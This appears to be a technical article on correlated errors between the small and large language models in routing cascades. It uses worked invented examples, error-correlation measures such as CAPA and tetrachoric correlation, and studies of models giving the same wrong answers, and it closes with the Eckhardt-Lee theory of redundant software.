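# Correlated errors in small-to-large model cascades: when both models are wrong and routing cannot help

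## How a cascade works and when the second model changes the answer

In a model cascade, a small, cheap AI model answers every request first, and a larger, more expensive model answers some of them again. In most current cascades, both are large language models, which are programs that generate text. Companies charge for them by the token, a unit somewhat shorter than a word. Passing a request from the small model to the large one is called *escalation*. The *router* is the rule or trained predictor that determines which model's answer the user receives.

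Operators build cascades to save money. Many requests are easy, and on these a small model often does as well as a large one at a fraction of the price. The second model can improve an answer only when it is right and the first is wrong. When both are wrong, even a perfect router cannot choose a correct answer, so these shared errors limit the accuracy of any cascade.

### Routers, confidence scores and thresholds

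There are two common ways to divide requests between models. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, reserve "routing" for picking one model per request before any model has answered, and use "cascading" for running larger and larger models in turn until an answer seems good enough. Both need a router in the broad sense, but the two routers use different information. A router that chooses beforehand has only the request and perhaps some facts about each model's price and speciality. A cascade's router also has the small model's answer and what Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, call response-level signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words. That extra information requires one small-model call on every request. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that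 a cascade is worth having only when the finished answer is a much better guide to quality than the request alone.

The usual signal is a confidence score, a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be right. It is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights a model gives to the letters A to D, scales them to add up to one, and picks the letter with the largest weight. A weight of 0.94 for B means the model clearly favours it, while 0.31, with the rest shared among the other three letters, means the model is close to guessing. Free text has no fixed list of options, so designers use substitutes. Some train a separate small model to judge whether an answer fits its question. Others sample several answers and check whether they agree. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) adapts this second method to a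 single small model by comparing its repeated responses to the same request.

The cascade keeps answers that score above a threshold and escalates requests whose answers score below it. Raising the threshold increases the share of requests escalated, usually written b, and therefore the cost.

A cascade depends on the score differing between good and bad answers, and sometimes it hardly does. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for educational assessment, with several small models as the first stage. Gemini Lite had the most accuracy to gain from a larger model, but its scores were so nearly uniform that the cascade could not pick out the cases to escalate. That cascade saved money but never matched the large model's accuracy. With GPT Nano, the cascade escalated 47% of decisions. Claude Haiku was already accurate and had an informative score, and its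 cascade matched the large model at close to the small model's cost.

If a small-model call costs C_s and a large-model call costs C_l, a cascade with escalation rate b costs an average of C_s + b·C_l per request, because every request goes through the small model first. The cascade is therefore cheaper than sending everything to the large model only while b stays below 1 − C_s/C_l. When a large-model call costs a hundred times as much as a small-model call, that limit is 99%, but it is much lower for models of similar size. The same formula applies to latency. Wang and colleagues measured 12.8 milliseconds per question for their small model and 19.6 for their large one, so on their hardware the cascade stops saving time once it escalates about 35% of requests. At 50%, it takes 22.6 milliseconds per question, more than the large model alone.

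### From FrugalGPT to current deployments

Viola and Jones used a cascade for face detection in 2004, and search engineers later used cascades to rank results. The version for language models dates from *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March 2023 prices of twelve commercial models. Ten million input tokens cost $0.20 with GPT-J, the cheapest, and $30 with GPT-4. *FrugalGPT* estimated that a small business using GPT-4 for customer service could spend over $21,000 a month.

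The best-known FrugalGPT cascade used three models to judge from a financial headline which way the price of gold had moved. GPT-J answered first, and a small trained model called DistilBERT scored the answer between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade returned the answer. Otherwise the headline went to a second cheap model, J1-L, whose answer needed only 0.37 to pass. If that answer also failed, the headline went to GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. When the target was only to match the accuracy of the best single model, the savings were 98.3% on the headlines, 73.3% on a set of legal sentences and 59.2% on a reading-comprehension test. Both the 98% and the 80% are quoted as "the" FrugalGPT result, but *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that they are different operating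 points of the same system. All these savings assume labelled training examples that resemble future requests, as Chen and colleagues state.

On September 30, 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced Auto Router, a product that chooses a model for each request. According to Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), a classifier evaluates how complex a request is and selects a model by weighing expected quality against token cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) adds that the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Auto Router chooses a model before any has answered, so it is a router without a cascade. Shared errors still limit it,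 because it can only return an answer that one of its models can give.

Three weeks later the company described its internal AI code reviewer, whose cost per run had doubled. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) credits the saving to both model routing and prompt caching (storing the processed form of text that recurs across requests), so the 68% does not measure the effect of routing alone.

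### Four outcomes of a second answer

When both models answer the same question, each can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Escalation changes whether the answer is correct in only two of them. Wang and colleagues call these a *rescue*, where the large model corrects the small one's mistake, and a *harm*, where it replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one. In the other two, either both models are right or both are wrong (a *joint failure*).

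The table lists each outcome and its count out of 1,000 questions. The counts are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Outcome | Small model | Large model | Effect of escalating | Questions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | none | 660 |
| Rescue | wrong | right | one more correct answer | 160 |
| Harm | right | wrong | one fewer correct answer | 40 |
| Joint failure | wrong | wrong | none | 140 |

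The small model is right on the 660 questions that both get right and on the 40 harms, so it scores 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The large model is right on the same 660 and on the 160 rescues, which makes 820, or 82%. The 660 appear in both sums. Subtract one sum from the other and they drop out, which leaves an identity that holds for any two models on any set of questions:

large-model accuracy = small-model accuracy + rescues − harms

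In the example, 70% + 16% − 4% = 82%. When a cascade escalates only some requests, its accuracy is still the small model's accuracy, plus the rescues and minus the harms among the requests it escalated. Joint failures do not appear in the formula. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) likewise states that escalation improves accuracy only where the current model is incorrect and the later answer is correct.

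The twelve-point gap between the two models is therefore a net figure. A gap of the same size could come from 120 rescues and no harms, or from 200 rescues and 80 harms. With the small model still at 70%, both models would fail on 180 questions in the first case and only 100 in the second. The accuracy scores would be the same in both cases, so an operator has to run both models on the same questions and compare their answers one by one to tell the cases apart.

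The same table gives the ceiling for any router that chooses between the two models' answers. An oracle router, which always picks a correct answer if either model gave one, would answer the 660, the 160 and the 40 correctly, for a total of 860. No router can do better than 86%, because both models are wrong on the remaining 140 questions. In general the ceiling is 1 − β, where β is the joint failure rate. Dekoninck and colleagues build the same limit into their theory of cascades, which treats the quality of a chain of models as the expected quality of the best answer in it. If a right answer counts as one and a wrong answer as zero, a two-model chain scores zero on any question both models get wrong.

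The ceiling can be low for real models. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from the same family with roughly four and eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from three standard benchmarks. On the held-out test questions, the small model scored 61.8% and the large one 68.9%, with the difference accounted for by 12.4% rescues and 5.3% harms. The small model was wrong on 38.2% of questions, and subtracting the rescues leaves 25.8% on which both models were wrong. A perfect router for this pair would therefore score 74.2%, because the large model also failed on about two thirds of the questions the small model got wrong.

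The paper's results for individual routers are harder to rely on than its overall accuracies and its rescue and harm rates, which at least agree with one another. The paper reports that when a quarter of requests were escalated, 69% of the calls to the large model were rescues. That would be 17% of all questions, but rescues make up only 12.4% of all questions.

Harms occur even though the large model is supposed to be the better one. Wang and colleagues attribute them to sensitivity to prompt wording, specialised knowledge and differences in answer format. Chen and colleagues had found many harms in 2023. Given the headline "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data", their cascade correctly classified the price as going down, while GPT-4 got it wrong. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right. The same happened with GPT-4 and GPT-3 on 13% of the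 reading-comprehension questions.

Avoiding harms is also the only way a two-model cascade can beat its own large model. In the invented example, a router that escalated every rescue and kept the small model's answer on every harm would reach 86%, four points above the large model, because it avoided all 40 harms. Moslem and Kelleher correctly write that well-designed routing can outperform the most powerful single model, but the margin can be no larger than the share of questions that a weaker model gets right and the strongest gets wrong, which can be tiny. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied cascades of models that grade written answers, with a cheap grader first and a costlier one as fallback. With one cheap grader, even the best cascade for each test with a graded scale kept at most 14 correct verdicts that the fallback would have got wrong.

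Choosing which requests to escalate under a fixed budget is a separate problem. The best rule ranks requests by the chance of a rescue minus the chance of a harm, but even when applied perfectly, it cannot exceed the same ceiling.

### Two ways a joint failure does damage

When both models would get a request wrong, the user receives a wrong answer whether or not the cascade calls the large model. If the small model's confidence score is above the threshold, the cascade returns the small model's answer, and the operator pays only for that call. In the operator's logs, the request looks the same as an easy one answered correctly. If the score is below the threshold, the cascade sends the request to the large model, and the operator also pays for a second call.

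Suppose the router in the invented example could tell exactly which of the small model's answers were wrong, which no real confidence score does. It would escalate 300 requests, of which 160 would be rescues and 140 joint failures, so 47% of the calls to the large model would still end in a wrong answer. If a large-model call costs ten times as much as a small one, the whole run costs 4,000 units (1,000 for the small model and 3,000 for the large). Of these, 1,400 units, or 35%, go to large-model calls on requests that both models get wrong.

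Suppose instead that the small model has high confidence on all 140 of those questions and low confidence on the 160 rescues. The cascade then escalates only the rescues, and total usage falls to 2,600 units. Accuracy is still 86%, but low confidence no longer helps identify the remaining errors, because the small model was confident on all of them.

Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases, and both kinds of damage occur in practice. Chen and colleagues describe a query on which every model in the chain gave the same answer. Their scoring model gave the early answers low scores, so the cascade ran every model and returned the answer it already had from the first. They left open how to avoid such calls. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* notes that each escalation takes a complete run of the large model.

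*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* provides evidence on the silent kind. The cheap grader's confidence was informative on six of the seven tests with graded scales, where its errors were concentrated among its less confident verdicts. But on all seven, the errors both graders shared peaked in the band where the cheap one was most confident, and a cascade keeps those verdicts.

Changing the confidence threshold does not change the number of queries that both models get wrong. Raising it sends more of these queries to the large model, which wastes calls because the large model is wrong too. Lowering it saves calls, but the cascade then returns more wrong answers without checking them with the large model.

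### When both models give the same wrong answer

It starts to matter whether two wrong answers match when someone compares them. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the small model answers Sydney while the large one answers Melbourne. Both are wrong, but anyone comparing them can tell that at least one must be, and so has a reason to look the answer up. If both models answer Sydney, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

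In the invented example, the two models give the same wrong answer on 90 of the 140 joint failures and different wrong answers on the other 50. They also agree on the 660 questions that both get right, since each question has one correct answer. They therefore agree on 660 + 90 = 750 questions. On 90 of these, or 12%, both are wrong, and comparing their answers cannot reveal the error. On the 250 questions where the models disagree, the large model is right on 160, the small model on 40 and neither on 50.

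If a person reviewed all 250 disagreements and always found the correct answer, accuracy would rise to 91%, past the 86% ceiling, because a person can supply an answer that neither model gave. The review would correct the 50 requests on which the models gave different wrong answers, leaving only the 90 on which they gave the same wrong answer. But finding every disagreement requires running both models on every request, which removes the saving that justified the cascade. In ordinary use, both answers are available only for requests that the router escalated.

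Agreement between the models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In the example, answers on which both models agree are right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for all of the large model's answers. Some cascades use agreement to decide when to escalate. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* describes one, Agreement-Based Cascading, which runs several models at the first stage and escalates when their answers disagree. If those models agree on a wrong answer, the cascade stops there.

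The invented share of matching errors, 90 out of 140 (64%), is not extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

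## How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports an 87% match between wrong answers, but whether that is high depends on how often the errors would have matched by chance. Two models that are both wrong on a two-option question must have given the same answer, while two unrelated mistakes on an open question would almost never match. Researchers also measure error overlap in several ways, and the same set of answers can score 0.39 on one measure and 0.75 on another.

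### Joint failures compared with chance

In the invented example, the small model is wrong on 30% of questions and the large model on 18%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.30 × 0.18 = 5.4% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 14%, about 2.6 times as many. A perfect router could therefore answer at most 86% of questions correctly, compared with 94.6% if the errors were independent.

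The joint failure rate, β, determines that ceiling, but it is a poor way to compare pairs of models because it also depends on how accurate the models are. Two models that each fail on half of all questions, with independent errors, fail together on 25% of questions, while two models that always fail on the same 10% fail together on only 10%.

The Pearson correlation takes accuracy into account. Score each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and write e_s and e_l for the error rates of the small and the large model. The correlation between their errors is then

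r = (β − e_s·e_l) / √(e_s(1 − e_s) · e_l(1 − e_l))

The numerator is the joint failure rate minus the rate that independent errors would produce. In the example it is 0.086, and the denominator is 0.176, so r is about 0.49. An r of 0 means the errors are independent. At these two error rates, each 0.1 increase in r adds about 1.8 percentage points to the joint failure rate and lowers the ceiling by the same amount.

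The Pearson correlation can reach 1 only when the two models have the same error rate. In the example, the small model makes 300 errors and the large one 180. Even if the small model had also failed on all 180 of those questions, r would be only 0.72, so 0.49 is more than two thirds of the maximum. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes the same problem with models' yes-or-no judgements of their own confidence. Two models can agree perfectly about which questions are hard and still show a low correlation because one answers yes more often.

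### The tetrachoric correlation

The tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each right or wrong answer depends on a hidden continuous quantity, roughly how hard the question is for that model. The model fails when the quantity passes a threshold, and a weaker model has a lower threshold. It also assumes that the two models' quantities follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between these quantities.

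*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to pairs of test questions instead of pairs of models, but the estimate works the same way. The first step sets each threshold from an observed error rate, and the second finds the correlation that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. In the invented example, the thresholds are 0.52 and 0.92 because a normal variable exceeds them on 30% and 18% of draws. With no hidden correlation, both variables would pass their thresholds on 5.4% of questions. A hidden correlation of about 0.75 raises that joint rate to 14%.

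That is well above the Pearson correlation of 0.49 for the same 1,000 questions. Reducing a graded quantity to right or wrong discards information, which lowers the Pearson correlation, and unequal error rates lower it further. If the small model had failed on all 180 of the large model's errors, the tetrachoric correlation would be 1, but the Pearson correlation would be only 0.72. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same construction, called a Gaussian copula, for larger groups of models. When every pair is equally correlated, each model's hidden quantity combines one factor shared by all the models with noise specific to that model. Correlations between these hidden quantities are not comparable with Pearson correlations from other studies, even though both may use the symbol ρ.

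The normal distribution is an assumption, and results from two models cannot test it. A table of four outcomes has three free values once the total is fixed. The tetrachoric model also has three parameters (two thresholds and a correlation), so it fits any such table exactly.

Two models can fail together because they are similar or because some questions are harder for both, and neither correlation separates these causes. Suppose half the questions are easy and each model fails on 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each model fails on 50%. Within each half, the errors are independent. Each model is then wrong on 30% of questions overall, and both are wrong on 13%, more than the 9% predicted by multiplying the overall rates. The Pearson correlation is 0.19, entirely because the questions vary in difficulty. A cascade answers the questions both models fail on wrongly whatever the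 cause, so the distinction matters little to its operator, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to conclude that the models have the same weaknesses.

### Agreement on the wrong answer and its chance baseline

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which other researchers had introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It counts the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and compares that share, c_obs, with the share that independent models of the same accuracy would reach, c_exp:

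k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the example, both models are right on 66% of questions and both wrong on 14%, so their observed agreement, c_obs, is 80%. Independent models with the same accuracies would agree on 0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18 = 62.8% of questions. Error consistency is therefore 17.2/37.2, or about 0.46, so the observed agreement is about 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

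The simplest measure of how often two models give the same wrong answer is their agreement rate when both are wrong. Here, they agree on 90 of 140 joint failures, or 64%. None of the earlier figures would change if they agreed on all 140 or on none. The agreement rate doesn't measure how often both models fail, so a pair with 14 joint failures and nine matching answers would have the same rate but a far higher ceiling.

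How often two models give the same wrong answer by chance depends on the number of options. A question with n options has n − 1 wrong ones, so if both models picked a wrong option at random, they would match with probability 1/(n − 1). That is one third for four options and one ninth for ten. An agreement rate of 64% is almost twice chance on a four-option test and nearly six times chance on a ten-option test.

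This baseline is usually too low, because models rarely choose the wrong options equally often. If 60% of failing models choose one wrong option and 20% choose each of the other two, two models with nothing else in common will match 44% of the time when both are wrong, instead of 33%. Preferences for particular answer letters also raise the match rate. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 models and rotated the order of the options. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the models' errors followed the letter rather than the question. Most of this pattern came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it, so letter preference is probably a minor problem for strong models.

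### What CAPA adds

Goel and colleagues designed a measure that treats different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the models' confidence. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Both terms change. To get c_obs, multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, add up the products for each question, and average over all questions. The result is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For c_exp, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probability that each model assigns to the correct option. Then

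c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

The first part is chance agreement on the right answer, and the second is chance agreement on a wrong one. Where probabilities are unavailable, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest. With these values and four options per question, the invented pair has a c_obs of 0.75, because the models agree on 750 of the 1,000 questions. Chance agreement is 0.574 + 0.018 = 0.592, which gives a CAPA of about 0.39. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.46 because 50 of the joint failures now count as disagreements.

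The probabilities have a larger effect, which the paper shows with a small example. Two models answer two questions, each with two options, and the first option is correct only on the first question. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models pick the first option each time, so they are both right on the first question and both wrong on the second, and error consistency is 1, its maximum. CAPA is only 0.21, because the second model is much less sure of its choices.

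Uncertainty lowers CAPA even between identical models. Two copies of a model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct option on every two-option question would score zero, because answers drawn from those probabilities would match no more often than chance. So CAPA can rise as models grow more confident, even if their chosen answers stay the same.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) raises two other objections to CAPA. CAPA counts agreement on correct answers, which is harmless, and its baseline assumes that models' errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The paper instead measures, among the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong, the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the invented example that is 90 out of 340, or 26%. The baseline for this share uses how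 often the wrong answers of all the other models in the study coincide on the same questions. If that rate were 60%, independent errors would produce a share of 7.6%, and the corrected score would be 0.20.

The choice between the two measures affects the size of the numbers more than the order of the model pairs. On the eight fixed-option benchmarks where both apply, Tieman and Markou found correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 between the rankings from the corrected versions.

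### Measurements on more than 350 models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that use questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For the third dataset, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to score how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs.

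When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer at an average rate of 0.423 on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 0.60 on Helm, taken over all pairs. Choosing uniformly at random among the wrong options would give 0.127 and one third, respectively. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. Most of the gap between the two averages comes from the number of answer options. As a share of the agreement possible beyond chance, the figures are 0.34 for Hugging Face and 0.40 for Helm.

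Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. A Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only Llama model unsurprisingly gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, so an operator would have gained almost nothing by combining them for variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting these two models.

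Résumé scores have no answer key, so two of the study's résumé measurements rely on human judgement. The researchers scored 450 of the pairs by hand, subtracted the human score from each model's score to get that model's error, and correlated the errors between models. For two models of average quality from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because if the human scorer was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model appears to make the same error on it.

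Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair contributes when the others stay fixed. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations, so its coefficients give the change for a model one standard deviation more accurate than average. For résumés, accuracy is the correlation between a model's scores and the human scores, and the outcome is the correlation between the two models' errors.

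| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 60,726 | 2,485 | 190 |
| Baseline | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Accuracy of one model | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Accuracy of the other | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Product of both accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
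| Variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

On Helm, accuracy has a large effect on agreement. For two models from different companies, the summed coefficients give a predicted agreement of 0.74 when both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy and 0.52 when both are one below. On Hugging Face, the corresponding figures are 0.45 and 0.39. Common origin matters more there, with a shared company and architecture together adding 0.14.

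When a cascade pairs a weak model with a strong one, the product of their accuracies is negative, and the regression predicts agreement of 0.58 on Helm and 0.38 on Hugging Face, both lower than for two strong models. A difference in size also lowers agreement on Hugging Face, by 0.02 per standard deviation. A small and a large model from different companies should therefore give the same wrong answer less often than the averages, but still well above chance.

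The regression on Hugging Face uses 60,726 pairs as observations, but these come from only 349 models, and pairs that share a model are not independent. Tieman and Markou found that 61% to 85% of the variation in their measure of shared failure came from individual models rather than particular pairs. Kim and colleagues' standard errors, some as low as 0.001, are therefore probably too small.

The other concerns how accuracy changes the set of questions both models get wrong. More accurate models fail together on fewer questions, and those that remain are more likely to have an especially plausible wrong option or a mistaken answer key. Agreement when both are wrong can then rise without the models becoming more alike in any other way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that their measure treats all wrong answers as equivalent, though some are closer to correct and better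 models may choose them more often. They also ran the regression on agreement when at least one model is wrong. On Hugging Face, the separate effects of each model's accuracy were then close to zero (0.0004 and −0.0006), while the product of the two accuracies still had an effect of 0.023. On Helm, all three effects remained positive.

### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues tested the link with capability directly, using 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and Big-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks). After removing questions whose text or answer differed between models' records, they had 11,828 from MMLU-Pro. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the other models in its group, excluding those from the same developer so that copies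 and close relatives would not inflate the result.

Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It did so in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most Big-Bench Hard tasks, though each of those tasks has at most 250 questions, so the estimates are noisy. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models. For example, Goel and colleagues measured a CAPA of 0.04 between the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.17 between their instruction-tuned versions.

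CAPA's dependence on confidence does not explain its upward trend, because a version that used only the chosen answers rose similarly, as did error consistency. Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the models' full probability distributions, varied widely and showed no clear trend. Goel and colleagues consider it unsuitable because it does not adjust for accuracy.

They also tested whether question difficulty could explain the result. If strong models fail mainly on very hard questions, and all models behave alike on those, errors would become more similar as accuracy rose. They graded each question by the share of models that answered it correctly, grouped the questions into difficulty bands, and computed average CAPA in each band. Average CAPA was roughly level across the bands, with a slight increase in the hardest, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. But the averages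 combine models of all capability levels, so they don't show how steeply error similarity rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty. The check also doesn't address tempting wrong options. CAPA's baseline assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, so it counts a shared preference for a tempting one as similarity between models.

Two models' errors can become more similar even as the models fail together less often. Suppose the two models in the invented example improved until their error rates were 10% and 5%, and the Pearson correlation of their errors rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Both would then fail on 4.4% of questions instead of 14%, and the accuracy ceiling would rise to 95.6%. But the large model alone would score 95%, so a perfect router could add only 0.6 percentage points, compared with four before. Rising error similarity is therefore a greater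 threat to the accuracy gained by adding a second model than to overall accuracy.

### Newer models and other kinds of task

The models in both 2025 studies are now old. The newest ones Kim and colleagues tested included Llama 3.3 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including the newer GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model answered every question five times. Their corrected score for shared wrong answers, which is 0 at chance and 1 at the maximum, averaged about 0.14.

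They also sorted the 703 pairs by how similarly the two models write. The score did not vary with similarity of meaning, but it did vary with a measure that uses a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in the order of the text. The most similar pairs on that measure scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086, so even the least similar pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than chance.

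When answers are numerical, researchers can directly correlate the sizes of two models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. Part of the correlation may come from the events, though, if error means the forecast minus the outcome, because an unexpected event then moves every model's error in the same direction.

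*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Single answers from two different models had errors that correlated at 0.59. Averaging each model's repeated answers first raised the correlation to 0.83, because averaging removes each model's random variation and leaves its consistent errors. A few items with extreme values inflated the 0.83 figure, and more robust calculations gave 0.60 to 0.69. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference.

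These results confirm that the problem also affects newer models and other tasks. They are weaker evidence on whether it grows with capability, since none of the three studies repeats Goel and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong groups. Two smaller studies suggest that it does not. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, its two best performers, and 0.09 after adjusting for how badly models did on each question overall. It used 62 questions and its own deviation score, so it cannot outweigh a study of 130 models.

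In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. At the two smaller sizes, the GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than in a baseline that preserves how often each model gives each answer. Ding does not report the same for the largest size. The comparison was exploratory, and size may not reflect ability here, because the full GPT-4.1 was right on 48% of the questions in the main experiment and the smaller "mini" version on 52%.

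### Small and large models from one family

Many operators build a cascade from two sizes of the same model, since one company sells both and the two accept the same prompts. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that such pairs share more errors. Newer evidence is mixed. The study of rough estimates found no distinguishable increase in correlation between models of the same family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured the errors of models that judge other models' answers, found about the same correlation between providers as within them. On Helm, the company effect was also smaller than the effect of accuracy.

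Wang and colleagues published enough data on one family pair, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to calculate most of the measures. The table shows the results alongside those for the invented example.

| Measure | Invented example | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate (rate if independent) | 14% (5.4%) | 25.8% (11.9%) | whether wrong answers match |
| Pearson correlation of errors | 0.49 | 0.62 | whether wrong answers match; maximum depends on error rates |
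| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.75 | 0.84 | whether wrong answers match; assumes normal hidden variables |
| Error consistency | 0.46 | 0.61 | whether wrong answers match |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 64% | no data | how often both are wrong |
| CAPA, chosen answers only | 0.39 | no data | unequal appeal of wrong options |

The real pair is more correlated than the invented one on every measure that applies to both. Some of this correlation may come from how the models were tested. Wang and colleagues combined three benchmarks of different difficulty, which by itself raises the correlation. They also had the models pick a letter without reasoning first, so a shared preference for certain letters could raise it further. They tested no pair from different families under the same conditions, so their result doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from the shared family and how much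 from the questions.

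## Why models make the same mistakes

Two models can both fail on a question because it is hard or because both have learned the same falsehood. When the question is hard, their wrong answers tend to differ. For example, two models asked for the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century surveyor will probably both guess wrong, but they will seldom guess the same day. When the models share a misconception, they give the same wrong answer. If many web pages wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, two models trained on those pages may both answer Sydney.

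Software engineers developed a theory of shared difficulty in the 1980s while studying whether several separately written programs would be safer than one. Airbus was already using two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

### The Eckhardt–Lee result

In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Early supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. If each failed on one input in a thousand, two would fail together on only one in a million.

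Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined drawing a program at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the probability that it fails on input x. For language models, x is a question and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn model gets it wrong.

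Suppose we draw two systems independently and give both the same question. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate over all questions is the average of θ(x)². Since the variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average,

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the rate of joint failure that independent failures would produce. The variance is positive whenever some questions are harder than others, and two systems will then fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they were built with no contact.

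In the earlier example, models fail on 10% of the easy half of the questions and 50% of the hard half. The mean of θ is 0.30. Both values lie 0.20 from the mean, so the variance is 0.04, and the joint failure rate is 0.30² + 0.04 = 0.13, or 13%. If one model fails, the chance that the other also fails rises from 30% to 43%, because the question is more likely to have come from the hard half.

The excess can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure, while on the remaining 1% the probability θ that a randomly drawn program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Averaged over all inputs, a program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs that failed independently would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but two programs in this example fail together on 0.37%, about 110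 times as many. When one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time. A cascade of two very accurate models could have the same problem if a few hard requests cause most of their errors.

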